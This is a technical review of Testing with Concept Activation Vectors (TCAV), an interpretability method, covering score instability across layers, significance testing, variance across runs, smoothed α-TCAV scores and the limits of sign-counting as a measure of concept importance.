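Suppose the shared part is (2, −1), and half of the examples add (0.2, 0.1) to it while the other half subtract it. For the CAV (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivities are 0.4 + 0.2 and 0.4 − 0.2. Both are positive, so the score is 1. The two groups' sensitivities have different signs only if the CAV lies in one of two opposite bands, each about 9 degrees wide and close to perpendicular to the shared part. A random direction would miss both bands about 95% of the time.

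Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so a random direction $v$ is almost always close to perpendicular to both the shared part and the individual parts $d_i$. The chance of an extreme score therefore depends on the ratio $r$ of the typical length of an individual part to the length of the shared part. If the individual parts point in many unrelated directions, so that the values $d_i \cdot v$ form a bell curve, the score for a random direction is $\Phi(Z/r)$. Here $Z$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that such a number is below $x$. A smaller $r$ makes scores near zero or one more likely.

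| Individual part relative to shared part ($r$) | Random directions scoring below 0.05 or above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 0 (linear layer) | 100% |
| 0.1 | 87% |
| 0.25 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% |

Half of the extreme scores are near 1 and half are near 0. Even when the individual parts are half as long as the shared part, four in ten random directions give a score that many readers would find impressive. This is one reason to compare a concept's scores with those of random CAVs, as the significance test does.

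Unlike random directions, CAVs for real concepts may have something in common. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports that at one layer of GoogLeNet, all the concepts tested had high scores for "zebra", including "dotted". A dominant shared gradient could produce this. Each CAV separated a texture from random photographs, so each probably pointed partly towards texture in general, and a shared gradient that favoured texture would have given all of them the same sign. *GCAV* does not test this explanation, but printing the gradients' average and spread would be an easy way to check it.

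### How far do neighbouring layers agree?

The theorem means that analysing the penultimate layer takes little computation, but the result is more widely useful only if earlier layers would give similar scores. Aslam and colleagues tested this on three image networks (Inception V3, ResNet-50 and DenseNet121) and RoBERTa. Their five datasets contained faces, skin lesions, artificial shapes, ImageNet photographs and Wikipedia comments. They tested 28 concepts in 50 concept-class combinations, computing 30 CAVs per concept unless they noted otherwise. They computed CAVs with support vector machines and again with SignalCAV, which for two groups of examples amounts to the difference between their mean activations.

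To compare a layer $l$ with the penultimate layer $p$, they take one minus the absolute difference between the two scores and average it over the set $\mathcal{C}$ of concepts:

$$\bar A(l, p) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \big(1 - |\mathrm{TCAV}_{c,l} - \mathrm{TCAV}_{c,p}|\big)$$

The agreement between two scores is the fraction of thresholds from 0 to 1 for which both scores fall on the same side. Scores of 1 and 0.7 fall on different sides only for thresholds between 0.7 and 1, so their agreement is 0.7.

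Aslam and colleagues report that agreement stays mostly above 0.75 up to four layers before the penultimate one, and they call separate tests of those layers redundant. But layers can have an agreement of 0.75 and still give conflicting scores. For a single concept, the penultimate and earlier scores could be 1 and 0.75, which are both above one half, or 0.6 and 0.35, which are on opposite sides of it. Because the measure is an average, three concepts in perfect agreement and a fourth that goes from 1 to 0 also give 0.75. The natural baseline is also above zero. If the penultimate scores were all 0 or 1 and an earlier layer gave an uninformative 0.5 for every concept, the agreement would be 0.5.

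The detailed results are uneven. These are the values for ResNet-50 with SignalCAV:

| Layers before the penultimate one | Faces | Skin lesions | Artificial shapes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.906 | 0.662 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.804 | 0.631 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.783 | 0.352 |

The ImageNet column covers stripes and several animal classes, the kind of question TCAV is best known for. Four layers back, the agreement is below the baseline of 0.5, so the penultimate layer would be a misleading substitute. Across the three image networks, four datasets and four layers, 10 of the 48 values are below 0.75 with SignalCAV, compared with 19 with support vector machines. The lowest SignalCAV value is 0.200, for DenseNet121 on faces, one layer before pooling. The next layer back has 0.999, so agreement does not simply decrease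 with distance. For RoBERTa, tested with three concepts, agreement is 1.000 at all five layers with SignalCAV and between 0.440 and 0.697 with support vector machines.

Some of the agreement is also guaranteed in advance. In ResNet-50 and Inception V3, only average pooling separates the last block from the penultimate layer. Subtracting two mean activations and then pooling gives the same vector as pooling first and then subtracting. With the same examples, SignalCAV therefore gives a dot product with the same sign at both layers, so the scores must match. This applies to eight of the 48 values, and six of those are exactly 1.000. The other two, both for artificial shapes, are 0.955 and 0.963, perhaps because the examples were not identical. Of the 40 values where agreement was not guaranteed, a quarter are below 0.75.

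On ImageNet, support vector machines gave higher agreement than SignalCAV for ResNet-50 at every layer except the last block, so Aslam and colleagues recommend using them for that dataset. They suspect that the difference of means gives a worse vector on this dataset. They may be right, but choosing a method by its agreement assumes that the layers should agree.

### Why layers disagree

Nicolson and colleagues give a reason to doubt that assumption. They call two CAVs in different layers consistent if a step along the first always has the same effect on the later activations as a step along the second. They prove that this is possible only if the part of the network between the layers is linear, or linear plus a periodic function whose period is the first CAV. A ReLU breaks this condition. A step of +1 leaves its output at zero for an input of −2, raises it by 0.5 for an input of −0.5, and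 raises it by 1 for an input of 1, so no single step in the later layer can match all three.

They also used gradient descent in a ResNet-50 to search for the vector in a later layer that best matched a given CAV for stripes. This vector was a closer match than the later layer's ordinary CAV, but still not exact. They speculate that CAVs in different layers represent different components of the same concept.

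To see how often this affects the scores, they checked which layers scored above the average for random CAVs and which below, for each concept and class. They rescaled the result so that 1 means all layers are on one side and 0 means an even split. The average was 0.868 for the ResNet-50 and 0.841 for a small network trained on artificial pictures of coloured shapes, so most layers are usually on the same side. But 14% of the values for the ResNet-50 and 23% for the small network were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers were on the other side. In the small network, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although classifiers could recognise the shapes with over 93% accuracy at each.

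### Forcing the layers to agree

He and colleagues treat such differences between layers as a defect to remove. Their method, GCAV, compresses the CAVs from all layers into vectors of equal length, trains a network to bring the vectors for the same concept closer together, and fuses them into one global vector. A decoder for each layer turns the global vector back into a CAV, which is then scored with the usual formula. The loss for the fusion step has one term to reduce the variance of the TCAV scores across layers and another to keep the new CAVs similar to the old ones.

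The following figures are for the class "zebra", with 50 images per concept and ten sets of random images. Each mean and standard deviation (SD) is across layers.

| Network | Concept | Mean, TCAV | SD, TCAV | Mean, GCAV | SD, GCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | dotted | 0.463 | 0.218 | 0.373 | 0.019 |
| GoogLeNet | striped | 0.783 | 0.185 | 0.699 | 0.042 |
| GoogLeNet | zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.232 | 0.503 | 0.027 |
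| MobileNetV2 | dotted | 0.484 | 0.130 | 0.408 | 0.021 |
| MobileNetV2 | striped | 0.601 | 0.145 | 0.600 | 0.017 |
| MobileNetV2 | zigzagged | 0.618 | 0.095 | 0.628 | 0.031 |

The original spread is large. A standard deviation of 0.218 around a mean of 0.463 means that an analyst could have reported "dotted" as a positive or a negative influence on "zebra" depending on the layer. (He and colleagues also report a range ratio, the difference between the highest and lowest score divided by the highest. Some of their values are above 1, which that formula cannot give, so the standard deviations are the safer figures.)

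GCAV makes the scores much steadier, but it was trained to do that, so the steadiness isn't evidence that they are more accurate. In MobileNetV2, zigzags scored slightly higher than stripes for zebras before GCAV was applied. They still do afterwards, and the smaller spread makes that ranking look more certain even if it is wrong.

Checks by He and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they removed the terms that keep the new CAVs similar to the old ones, the scores fell to about 0.5 at every layer, so they were very consistent but gave no information about any concept. With other settings, the mean score of stripes for zebras in GoogLeNet ranged from 0.510 to 0.841, compared with 0.699 under the settings they chose. An analyst could therefore report anything from no consistent influence to a strong majority by changing the weights in the loss, and the variance does not show which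 weights are right.

There is better evidence that GCAV makes the scores harder to manipulate. He et al. altered the "dotted" images so that their activations at one layer resembled those of striped images. The ordinary score at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the GCAV score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. The protection was weaker for the average across layers, which rose from 0.46 to 0.75 with the ordinary method and from 0.37 to 0.53 with GCAV. They also show maps in which GCAV concentrates more on the zebra's body and less on the background, but they judged these by eye.

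*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* shows that stable results are not necessarily accurate. One method it compared was a regression of the melanoma logit on estimates of which concepts each image contained. This method's results were the most stable when the study retrained the networks, with an average correlation of 0.976. In all six main networks, it assigned a negative influence to regression structures, a sign that doctors look for in skin lesions. But changing generated images to show more of these structures raised the melanoma logit. At least one of the two results must be misleading about what the networks use, and the high correlation does not help to decide which.

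## Could an extreme score be an accident of the examples used?

Any two sets of photographs give a CAV, even if both sets are random, and at some layers such a meaningless CAV is quite likely to score near 0 or 1. A score of 0.95 from one run therefore proves little. Kim and colleagues proposed a significance test for this problem in 2018.

### The original test

The analyst trains many CAVs instead of one, typically 500. Every run combines the same concept examples with a new batch of random reference examples and produces its own TCAV score. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain. If the scores from $s$ runs have mean $\bar T$ and standard deviation $d$, the test statistic is

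$$t = \frac{\bar T - 0.5}{d/\sqrt{s}}.$$

The denominator is the standard error, the typical error in the mean of $s$ independent scores. If $t$ is far enough from zero in either direction, Kim and colleagues consider the concept significantly related to the class.

Suppose ten runs for one concept have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Then $t$ is 9.5, which is clearly significant. For another concept, seven runs score 0.95 and three score 0.05. The standard deviation is 0.43, so $t$ is only 1.3, even though the mean of 0.68 might suggest a moderate positive influence. Chance alone would produce a $t$ at least that far from zero about one time in five. An analyst who had stopped after one run would probably have reported 0.95.

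Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests $m$ to limit the chance of even one false positive. They use $m = 2$, which lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.025. This is lenient for the number of results they show. Their chart for golf balls in GoogLeNet covers three textures at ten layers, or 30 tests. If none of the textures were related to golf balls, a threshold of 0.025 would still produce 0.75 false positives on average. Correcting for all 30 tests would lower the threshold to about 0.0017.

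The test removed the suspiciously high score of "dotted" for zebras, which is encouraging because nothing in the calculation specifies that zebras aren't dotted. But this is a single case that people judged by common sense, and it doesn't show how often the test keeps a meaningless concept or discards a real one.

### What a significant result leaves open

With enough runs, even a tiny departure from 0.5 is statistically significant. If 500 runs have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.0045 and $t$ is about 4.5. If the true mean were 0.5, the chance of a value that extreme would be about 1 in 100,000. Yet hardly anyone would think a score of 0.52 shows an important influence. At the corrected threshold, almost any mean outside 0.49 to 0.51 passes. With ten runs and the same standard deviation, the mean would have to be above about 0.585 or below about 0.415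 to pass. Reporting that a score passed the significance test is therefore not very informative without the number of runs.

The test also assumes that the neutral score is 0.5, but exact zeros lower it. If the neutral score were 0.4, a concept with no consistent effect would have a $t$ of about −22 over 500 runs with a standard deviation of 0.1.

A more serious gap is that every run reuses the same concept examples. The test shows whether a result holds across different reference examples, but a result that passes might still change with different concept examples.

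To see how much this matters, suppose that the "concept" is nothing but 50 random photographs. Each of 500 runs compares them with 50 other random photographs, using the difference of means as the CAV. Take a layer where every class example has the same gradient $g$, so that each run scores either 0 or 1. If $m_C$ is the mean activation of the "concept" and $m_j$ the mean activation of the reference examples in run $j$, that run scores 1 if

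$$g \cdot m_C > g \cdot m_j.$$

The left side is the same in all 500 runs. If these 50 photographs happen to have a high value of $g \cdot m_C$, most runs will score 1, and if the value is low, most will score 0. Since all 501 sets are random, $g \cdot m_C$ is equally likely to take any place in their ranking, so the number of runs that score 1 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 500. The t-test, at a threshold of 0.025, gives a non-significant result only if that number is between 225 and 275. This meaningless concept will therefore test as significant about 90% of the time.

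The problem remains with fewer runs. With ten runs, a random set gets ten equal scores 2 times in 11, or 18% of the time. If the runs were independent, like coin tosses, this would happen only 0.2% of the time. At layers where the gradients differ between examples, the scores are less extreme, but the runs still share any accidental features of the concept examples.

A better baseline comes from treating random sets exactly like the concept. The analyst substitutes, say, 100 random sets for the concept set, one at a time, computes a multi-run score for each, and counts how many are at least as extreme as the concept's. In the calculation above, one random set in five would have a multi-run score above 0.9 or below 0.1, so a concept score of 0.9 would not be unusual. Subtracting the average score of random CAVs, as the melanoma study does, isn't enough because the average doesn't measure their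 spread.

With enough concept photographs, the analyst can also draw a new selection for each run. This shows how much the score depends on which photographs were picked, but it cannot reveal a fault that all the photographs share, such as stripes that appear only on T-shirts.

### How many reference examples are enough?

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how CAVs and scores vary between runs when the concept examples stay fixed. They measured a CAV's variability as the sum of the variances of its entries. In their main theorem, they proved that for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, this sum falls in proportion to $1/N$ as the number of reference examples $N$ grows, under some technical conditions.

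When the CAV is a difference of means, its variance between runs is proportional to $1/N$. Only the mean of $N$ random activations changes between runs, and the variance of a mean of $N$ independent values is $1/N$ times the variance of one value. The variance of each class example's concept sensitivity is also proportional to $1/N$, because the sensitivity is a dot product of the CAV with a fixed gradient.

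They tested this on four kinds of data: photographs, film reviews, census records used to predict income, and pairs of images and text. For each kind, they increased $N$ from 10 to 300 and trained 50 CAVs at each value, drawing the reference examples from a pool of 1,000 to 50,000. They repeated the procedure ten times. They conclude that the variance of the CAVs falls roughly as $1/N$ in all four, while the variance of the TCAV scores often falls at first and then levels off.

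They summarised many of their results with curves of the form $a/N + b$, where $b$ is the part of the variance that does not shrink as $N$ grows. The table below gives the values of these curves at the smallest and largest $N$ for one layer of an image network (ResNet-50, layer2) and one layer of a network that classifies film reviews (BERT, encoder layer 4).

| Network | Method for the CAV | CAV variance, $N$ = 10 | CAV variance, $N$ = 300 | SD of score, $N$ = 10 | SD of score, $N$ = 300 |
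|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.073 | 0.038 |
| ResNet-50 | support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.069 | 0.056 |
| ResNet-50 | difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.022 |
| BERT | logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| BERT | support vector machine | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| BERT | difference of means | 0.33 | 0.011 | 0.21 | 0.039 |

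If the $1/N$ rule held exactly, 30 times as many reference examples would divide the CAV variance by 30 and the standard deviation of the score by about 5.5. The difference of means comes close to this for BERT. Support vector machines, the default in the original TCAV code, fall well short of it, and for ResNet-50 their CAV variance falls by only about a third. Wenkmann and Garreau expect slow convergence in some settings because the theorem describes what happens as $N$ grows without limit, so an analyst with 300 reference examples and the default settings should not count on the $1/N$ rule.

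The scores for BERT also vary a lot between runs. With logistic regression and 300 reference examples, their standard deviation is 0.15, so one run could easily give 0.5 and the next 0.7.

### Why the scores level off

Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the levelling off to borderline examples, whose sensitivities are so close to zero that their signs keep switching even when the CAV barely changes.

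Suppose that 10% of the zebra photographs would have a sensitivity of zero if the CAV came from unlimited reference examples. If they all change sign together, the score changes by 0.1 between runs and its standard deviation is 0.05, however large the number of reference examples, $N$, is. If they change sign independently, the changes partly cancel and the standard deviation is smaller. Photographs whose sensitivity is close to zero, but not exactly zero, can need very many reference examples before their sign is stable. Let $\mu$ be the sensitivity of one such photograph with unlimited reference examples, and $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ the standard deviation of its sensitivity between runs. If $\mu$ is 2% of $\sigma$, getting the sign right in 95% of runs takes about 6,800 reference examples.

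This explanation is plausible, but the table suggests that it isn't the only one. For both networks, the scores level off most with support vector machines and least with the difference of means. The CAVs from support vector machines also keep varying the most. With the difference of means, the fitted curve for BERT has almost no constant part. Some of the levelling off may therefore come from CAVs that are still varying.

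In a separate experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples, redrawing them from a larger pool for each run. Using more examples generally made the CAVs and sensitivities steadier, but the TCAV scores improved less predictably. This supports the point that the choice of concept examples is itself a source of random variation.

### When does averaging over runs help?

The average of $s$ independent scores has $1/s$ times the variance of a single score. Wenkmann and Garreau checked this by dividing 2,000 random photographs into more and more batches and training one CAV per batch. The variance of the average score fell as the number of batches grew, even though each CAV was trained on fewer photographs. They therefore advise analysts who want stable scores to use many runs of modest size.

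Their fitted curves show where the benefit comes from. If a run with $N$ reference examples has a variance of $a/N + b$, and the analyst divides $R$ examples equally among $s$ runs, each run has $N = R/s$ and the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{a s}{R} + b\right) = \frac{a}{R} + \frac{b}{s}.$$

Splitting reduces only the second term. For ResNet-50 with logistic regression and 2,000 photographs, the standard deviation would be about 0.012 with 10 runs and 0.006 with 100. For BERT with the difference of means, $b$ is practically zero, so the standard deviation would be about 0.015 with either number of runs. The advice is therefore most useful with methods whose scores level off, including the default one.

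The average score over many runs also depends on how many reference examples each run uses, which the variance does not show. A CAV from fewer examples is noisier, so its sensitivities more often have the wrong sign, and the expected score moves towards one half. Suppose that a class example has a positive sensitivity in 66% of runs with 50 reference examples each, and in 90% of runs with 500. If all the class examples were like this one, an analyst who averaged 500 runs of the first kind would report about 0.66, and an analyst who averaged 500 of the second kind would report about 0.90, for the same network, concept and class. Both averages would be very stable, and neither analyst would have made a mistake. To compare multi-run scores, one needs to know how many reference examples each run used.

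### Replacing the count with a smooth function

Schnoor and colleagues instead change the score itself. Their method, α-TCAV, replaces the ordinary count's jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve. A sensitivity $S$ contributes $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $\Phi$ is again the probability that a standard normal random number is below the given value. This contribution is 0.5 at $S = 0$, close to 1 for large positive sensitivities and close to 0 for large negative ones. $\alpha$ sets the steepness of the curve. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, every example's contribution approaches 0.5, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the score approaches the ordinary count.

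A good value of $\alpha$ depends on how uncertain the sensitivity is, and this differs between class examples. For a whole class, Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each sensitivity by its own standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}^{(\kappa)} = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\, \frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right)$$

Here $\tau(x)$ is the standard deviation of example $x$'s sensitivity across many new draws of the concept and reference examples. The number $\kappa$ replaces $\alpha$ and is the same for all class examples.

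With the difference of means, $\tau(x)$ is easy to estimate. The analyst computes the dot product of the gradient for $x$ with the activation of every concept example and every reference example. The sensitivity is the difference between the two groups' averages, and $\tau(x)$ is the standard error of that difference:

$$\tau(x)^2 = \frac{\text{variance among concept examples}}{\text{number of concept examples}} + \frac{\text{variance among reference examples}}{\text{number of reference examples}}$$

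The ratio $S(x)/\tau(x)$ is thus the usual statistic for comparing the means of two groups. For example, suppose the dot products average 1.2 for 50 concept examples and 0.8 for 50 reference examples, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The sensitivity $S(x)$ and $\tau(x)$ are both 0.4, so the ratio is 1. The ordinary score would count this class example as 1, but with $\kappa = 1$ it contributes $\Phi(1)$, or 0.84.

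Unlike the t-test over runs, this formula includes the randomness in the choice of concept examples. With 50 concept examples and 2,000 reference examples, and the same variance in both groups, the concept examples account for 98% of $\tau(x)^2$. Adding reference examples would reduce only the other 2%. Concept photographs may be more alike than random ones, which would lower their share, but they would probably still account for most of $\tau(x)^2$.

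Schnoor and colleagues recommend two values of $\kappa$ for different purposes:

- With $\kappa = 1$, written $\alpha^\dagger$, each class example contributes the probability that its true sensitivity is positive. "True" here refers to the CAV that unlimited examples of the same kind would give. The calculation assumes that the sensitivities are normally distributed between draws and that no value of the true sensitivity is favoured in advance.
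- With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, written $\alpha^*$, the expected score is the same as for an average of $s$ ordinary runs that share the same data. The variance is never larger, and for a concept with no influence it is about a third smaller. (An earlier version of the paper, which used a different smooth curve, put the reduction at about half.)

In both cases, the size of a sensitivity matters only relative to its uncertainty. With enough examples, $\tau(x)$ becomes so small that even a tiny positive sensitivity contributes almost 1. The smooth score therefore measures how certain the sign is, not the strength of the influence.

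### One class example with a weak or strong signal

Schnoor and colleagues compare the methods using a model with a single class example whose sensitivity is normally distributed across draws. The comparison depends on the ratio of the true sensitivity to its standard deviation when one CAV uses all the data. They consider a weak signal, with a ratio of 0.4, for which one CAV gives a positive sensitivity in $\Phi(0.4)$, or about 66%, of draws.

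Dividing the same data among five runs makes the standard deviation in each run $\sqrt{5}$ times as large, so the ratio falls to 0.18 and each run has about a 57% probability of a positive sensitivity. The table also gives the model's results for a stronger signal, with a ratio of 2.

| Method | Expected score, ratio 0.4 | SD, ratio 0.4 | Expected score, ratio 2 | SD, ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
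| One CAV, ordinary count | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Average of five runs, ordinary count | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| One CAV, smooth score with $\kappa = 1/2$ ($\alpha^*$) | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| One CAV, smooth score with $\kappa = 1$ ($\alpha^\dagger$) | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

For the weak signal, the score from five runs is much steadier than the score from one, but its expected value is closer to one half. For the strong signal, splitting the data makes the score less decisive and slightly less stable. Schnoor and colleagues say that averaging reduces variance overall, but in their own model it does so only if the signal is fairly weak. The smooth score with $\kappa = 1/2$ matches the expected score of the five runs in both cases and varies less.

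A stable score can still be inaccurate. The true sensitivity is positive, so the correct score is 1. For the weak signal, the ordinary count from one CAV has an average squared error of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from a constant score of 0.5. The other three methods have errors between 0.21 and 0.24, only slightly better than the constant score. The data doesn't contain enough information, and no scoring method can fix that. For the strong signal, one CAV has an error of about 0.02 with either the ordinary count or $\kappa = 1$, while the average of five runs has an error of 0.06.

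### The experiment with bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues also tested the methods on CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled with species and attributes. They kept a network's image representations fixed and trained a new non-linear classifier on top of them, repeating this with three random seeds. They chose ten attributes as concepts and ten species as classes, and computed CAVs as differences of means from a total of 40, 160 or 400 examples. For each setting, they drew the examples 250 times and applied all the methods to the same draws. The multi-run score used five equal batches, so with 40 examples each batch had eight.

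To get a target for judging the scores, they computed a reference CAV from a larger set of photographs and recorded the sign of each test photograph's sensitivity to it. They used only clear signs, where the estimate was more than 2.576 standard errors from zero. They then calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each photograph's score (between 0 and 1) and its target (0 or 1). Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25.

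There were two kinds of reference CAV. The pooled CAV is the difference between all photographs with the attribute and all those without it. It may partly reflect species, because an attribute such as a certain wing colour is common in some species and rare in others. The balanced CAV compares photographs with and without the attribute within each species, then averages over species.

The ordinary count from one CAV varied the most between draws, and $\alpha^*$ varied the least. For whole classes, the errors of $\alpha^*$ were close to those of the multi-run score, as intended. With the pooled reference, $\alpha^\dagger$ had the best Brier scores overall. With the balanced reference, $\alpha^*$ was generally more robust, probably because it stays closer to 0.5 and so has a smaller error when the CAV points in a somewhat wrong direction.

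For some of the smooth scores, whole-class errors, measured against the balanced reference, rose slightly as the number of examples grew. More examples brought the CAV closer to the pooled direction, which was not the direction the target used. An analyst who watched only the variance would have seen steady improvement and missed the rise in error.

The experiment is good evidence that the smooth scores predict what a CAV computed from more data would give. As Schnoor and colleagues acknowledge, it is not evidence that the attribute itself influences the network. The sign for the reference CAV can misrepresent the attribute's influence for the same reasons as the sign for any other CAV.

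### Many small runs or one large one?

Wenkmann and Garreau advise analysts to divide the reference examples among many runs of modest size, while Schnoor and colleagues advise them to put all the data into a single CAV. Their advice differs because they are trying to optimise different things.

Wenkmann and Garreau keep the ordinary count and look for the way to compute it that varies least between repetitions. They don't ask whether the stable value is close to the right one. When the purpose is to use the CAV itself, for example to steer a network, they also recommend computing one CAV from as many reference examples as possible. Schnoor and colleagues want each class example's contribution to reflect the evidence in the data about the sign of its sensitivity. Splitting the data loses some of that evidence, while the smooth curve removes the instability that made averaging necessary.

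The advice to train one CAV therefore depends on using the smooth score. With the ordinary count, one CAV gives the most variable result in the table when the signal is weak, and an analyst cannot tell from a single score whether it was weak. If the software offers only the ordinary count, it is better to do several runs and report the number of runs, the number of reference examples in each, and the individual scores.

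If the smooth score is available, one CAV with $\kappa = 1$ makes better use of the same data, and it takes the concept examples into account. Its main weakness is that $\tau(x)$ has to be estimated. The proof that $\alpha^*$ never varies more than the multi-run score assumes the analyst knows the CAV's true covariance, and an estimate from a few dozen examples may be inaccurate. $\tau(x)$ is also harder to calculate for CAVs from trained classifiers than for a difference of means.

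The choice matters less for ranking concepts. In the bird experiment, $\alpha^*$ ranked the concepts in almost the same order as the multi-run score did, and $\alpha^\dagger$ ranked them in almost the same order as the ordinary count did.

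## Does the score measure how much a concept matters?

A TCAV score measures how consistently a small step along the CAV raises the logit, but analysts often treat it as a measure of strength. According to Captum's tutorial on film reviews, for example, a higher score means a more important concept.

Two invented concepts show how treating the score as a measure of importance can go wrong. In a class of 100 examples, concept A has a sensitivity of +0.001 for every example. Concept B has a sensitivity of +5 for 60 examples and −0.1 for the other 40.

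| Measure | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV score | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Mean sensitivity | 0.001 | 2.96 |
| Median sensitivity | 0.001 | 5 |

The score ranks A first, although B's mean sensitivity is almost 3,000 times as large. A significance test would not correct the ranking, because A passes easily if its sensitivities are positive in every run. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more concrete example, in which "grass" and "dimples" might have the same score for the class "golf ball" even if one contributes far more to the prediction.

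### Why count signs at all?

Kim and colleagues chose a proportion because it is easy to interpret for a whole class. It is clear what it means for a small step towards stripes to raise the zebra logit for 90% of the photographs, but a mean sensitivity of 2.96 means little without something to compare it with.

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, add that the scale of the sensitivities is not known in advance. Suppose an engineer multiplies all of a layer's activations by 10 and divides the next layer's weights by 10. The network gives the same outputs, but the logit now changes a tenth as fast per unit of activation. With a CAV of length one, B's mean sensitivity drops from 2.96 to 0.296, while its TCAV score stays at 0.6. This makes the sizes of sensitivities hard to compare between layers or networks.

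Counting signs also limits the effect of outliers. If one photograph has a sensitivity of +50 and the other 99 have −0.1 each, the mean is +0.40 but the score is 0.01, which better describes the typical photograph.

An analyst can keep the size of the dot product between the gradient and the CAV, without the arbitrary scale, by using a difference of means as the CAV and not rescaling it to length one. Multiplying the activations by 10 then makes the CAV ten times as long and the gradient a tenth as long, so their dot product stays the same. The dot product estimates how much the logit would change if the activation moved by the average difference between concept and reference examples. This is easier to interpret, but it still assumes that the logit changes at the same rate over the whole distance.

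### When the network has already seen enough stripes

That assumption fails when the network's response levels off. Let $u$ be an activation's position along the CAV for stripes, and suppose that the zebra logit is

$$h(u) = 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u - 1).$$

The zebra logit rises from 0 to 8 as $u$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 8 for larger $u$. The only other class is "horse", with a logit of 5. If all 100 zebra photographs show clear stripes and have $u = 3$, each has a zebra logit of 8 and a zebra probability of 95%. A small step towards stripes doesn't change the logit, so every sensitivity is zero and the TCAV score is 0. Yet moving the activation back to $u = 0$, which removes the stripes, would lower the zebra probability to 0.7%.

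Replacing ten of the photographs with distant zebras whose faint stripes put them at $u = 0.5$ raises the score to 0.1, because their sensitivity is 8. These are the zebras the network gets wrong, with a zebra probability of only 27%. The score here depends on how many photographs show faint stripes, which has little to do with how much the network relies on stripes.

Exact zeros seem to be rare in real networks, but a nearly flat response causes the same problem. The 100 plainly striped zebras would have a score of 1 if the logit kept rising at a rate of 0.001 beyond $u = 1$, and a score of 0 if it fell at that rate. In both cases, removing the stripes would lower the logit by about 8. The mean sensitivity would be only 0.001 or −0.001, so it wouldn't reflect that drop either.

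Schrouff and colleagues point out that a high sensitivity can be equally misleading, because the increase it predicts might take the output from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) distinguishes sensitivity, which measures how the output changes, from attribution, which measures how much something contributed to the network's actual output.

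### When a rival class gains more

Even a large increase in the zebra logit need not make "zebra" more probable. The softmax computes the probability of class $k$ from all the logits:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{h_k}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

Let $S_j$ be the concept sensitivity of class $j$ for the same photograph and CAV. The rate at which the probability of class $k$ changes along the CAV is

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial v} = p_k\Big(S_k - \sum_j p_j S_j\Big).$$

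The sum is the average sensitivity of all the classes, weighted by their probabilities. The probability of "zebra" rises only if that class's sensitivity is above this average.

Suppose that "okapi", an animal with striped legs, is a strong rival.

| Class | Probability | Sensitivity of the logit | Rate of change of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | 0.70 | +1 | −0.49 |
| okapi | 0.25 | +4 | +0.575 |
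| horse | 0.05 | 0 | −0.085 |

The weighted average is 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.7, which is more than the zebra logit's sensitivity of 1. If the logits keep rising at these rates, a step of 0.1 along the CAV lowers the zebra probability from 70% to about 65%. If all the zebra photographs have these values, the logit-based TCAV score is 1, even though a step towards stripes makes "zebra" less probable for each of them.

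Logits are also partly arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount varies with the activation. If we subtract $2u$ from all three logits in the example, the sensitivities become −1, +2 and −2. The network still gives the same probabilities for every input, but its logit-based score for stripes drops from 1 to 0.

Using the logarithm of the probability solves both problems. Its rate of change is the expression in brackets in the formula above, which is −0.7 before and after the subtraction. The official TCAV code already does this, because it differentiates the cross-entropy loss. If the analyst wants to compare the class with a particular rival, the difference $S_k - S_j$ is more informative. In the example it is −3 for zebra against okapi and +1 for zebra against horse, so stripes favour "zebra" over "horse" but not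 over "okapi".

### Magnitude scores

The mean sensitivity is the simplest alternative to counting signs, and it ranks concept B above concept A. The sum would give the same ranking, but it doubles when the analyst uses twice as many class examples. Positive and negative sensitivities cancel in the mean, so the analyst also needs the mean absolute sensitivity.

Captum's two definitions of magnitude rank A and B differently. Its source code computes the ordinary mean, which puts B first. The formula on its reference page divides the total size of the positive sensitivities by the total size of all sensitivities. This puts A first, with 1.00 against 300/304, or 0.99, for B. That ratio cannot measure the size of an effect, because multiplying every sensitivity by 1,000 would leave it unchanged.

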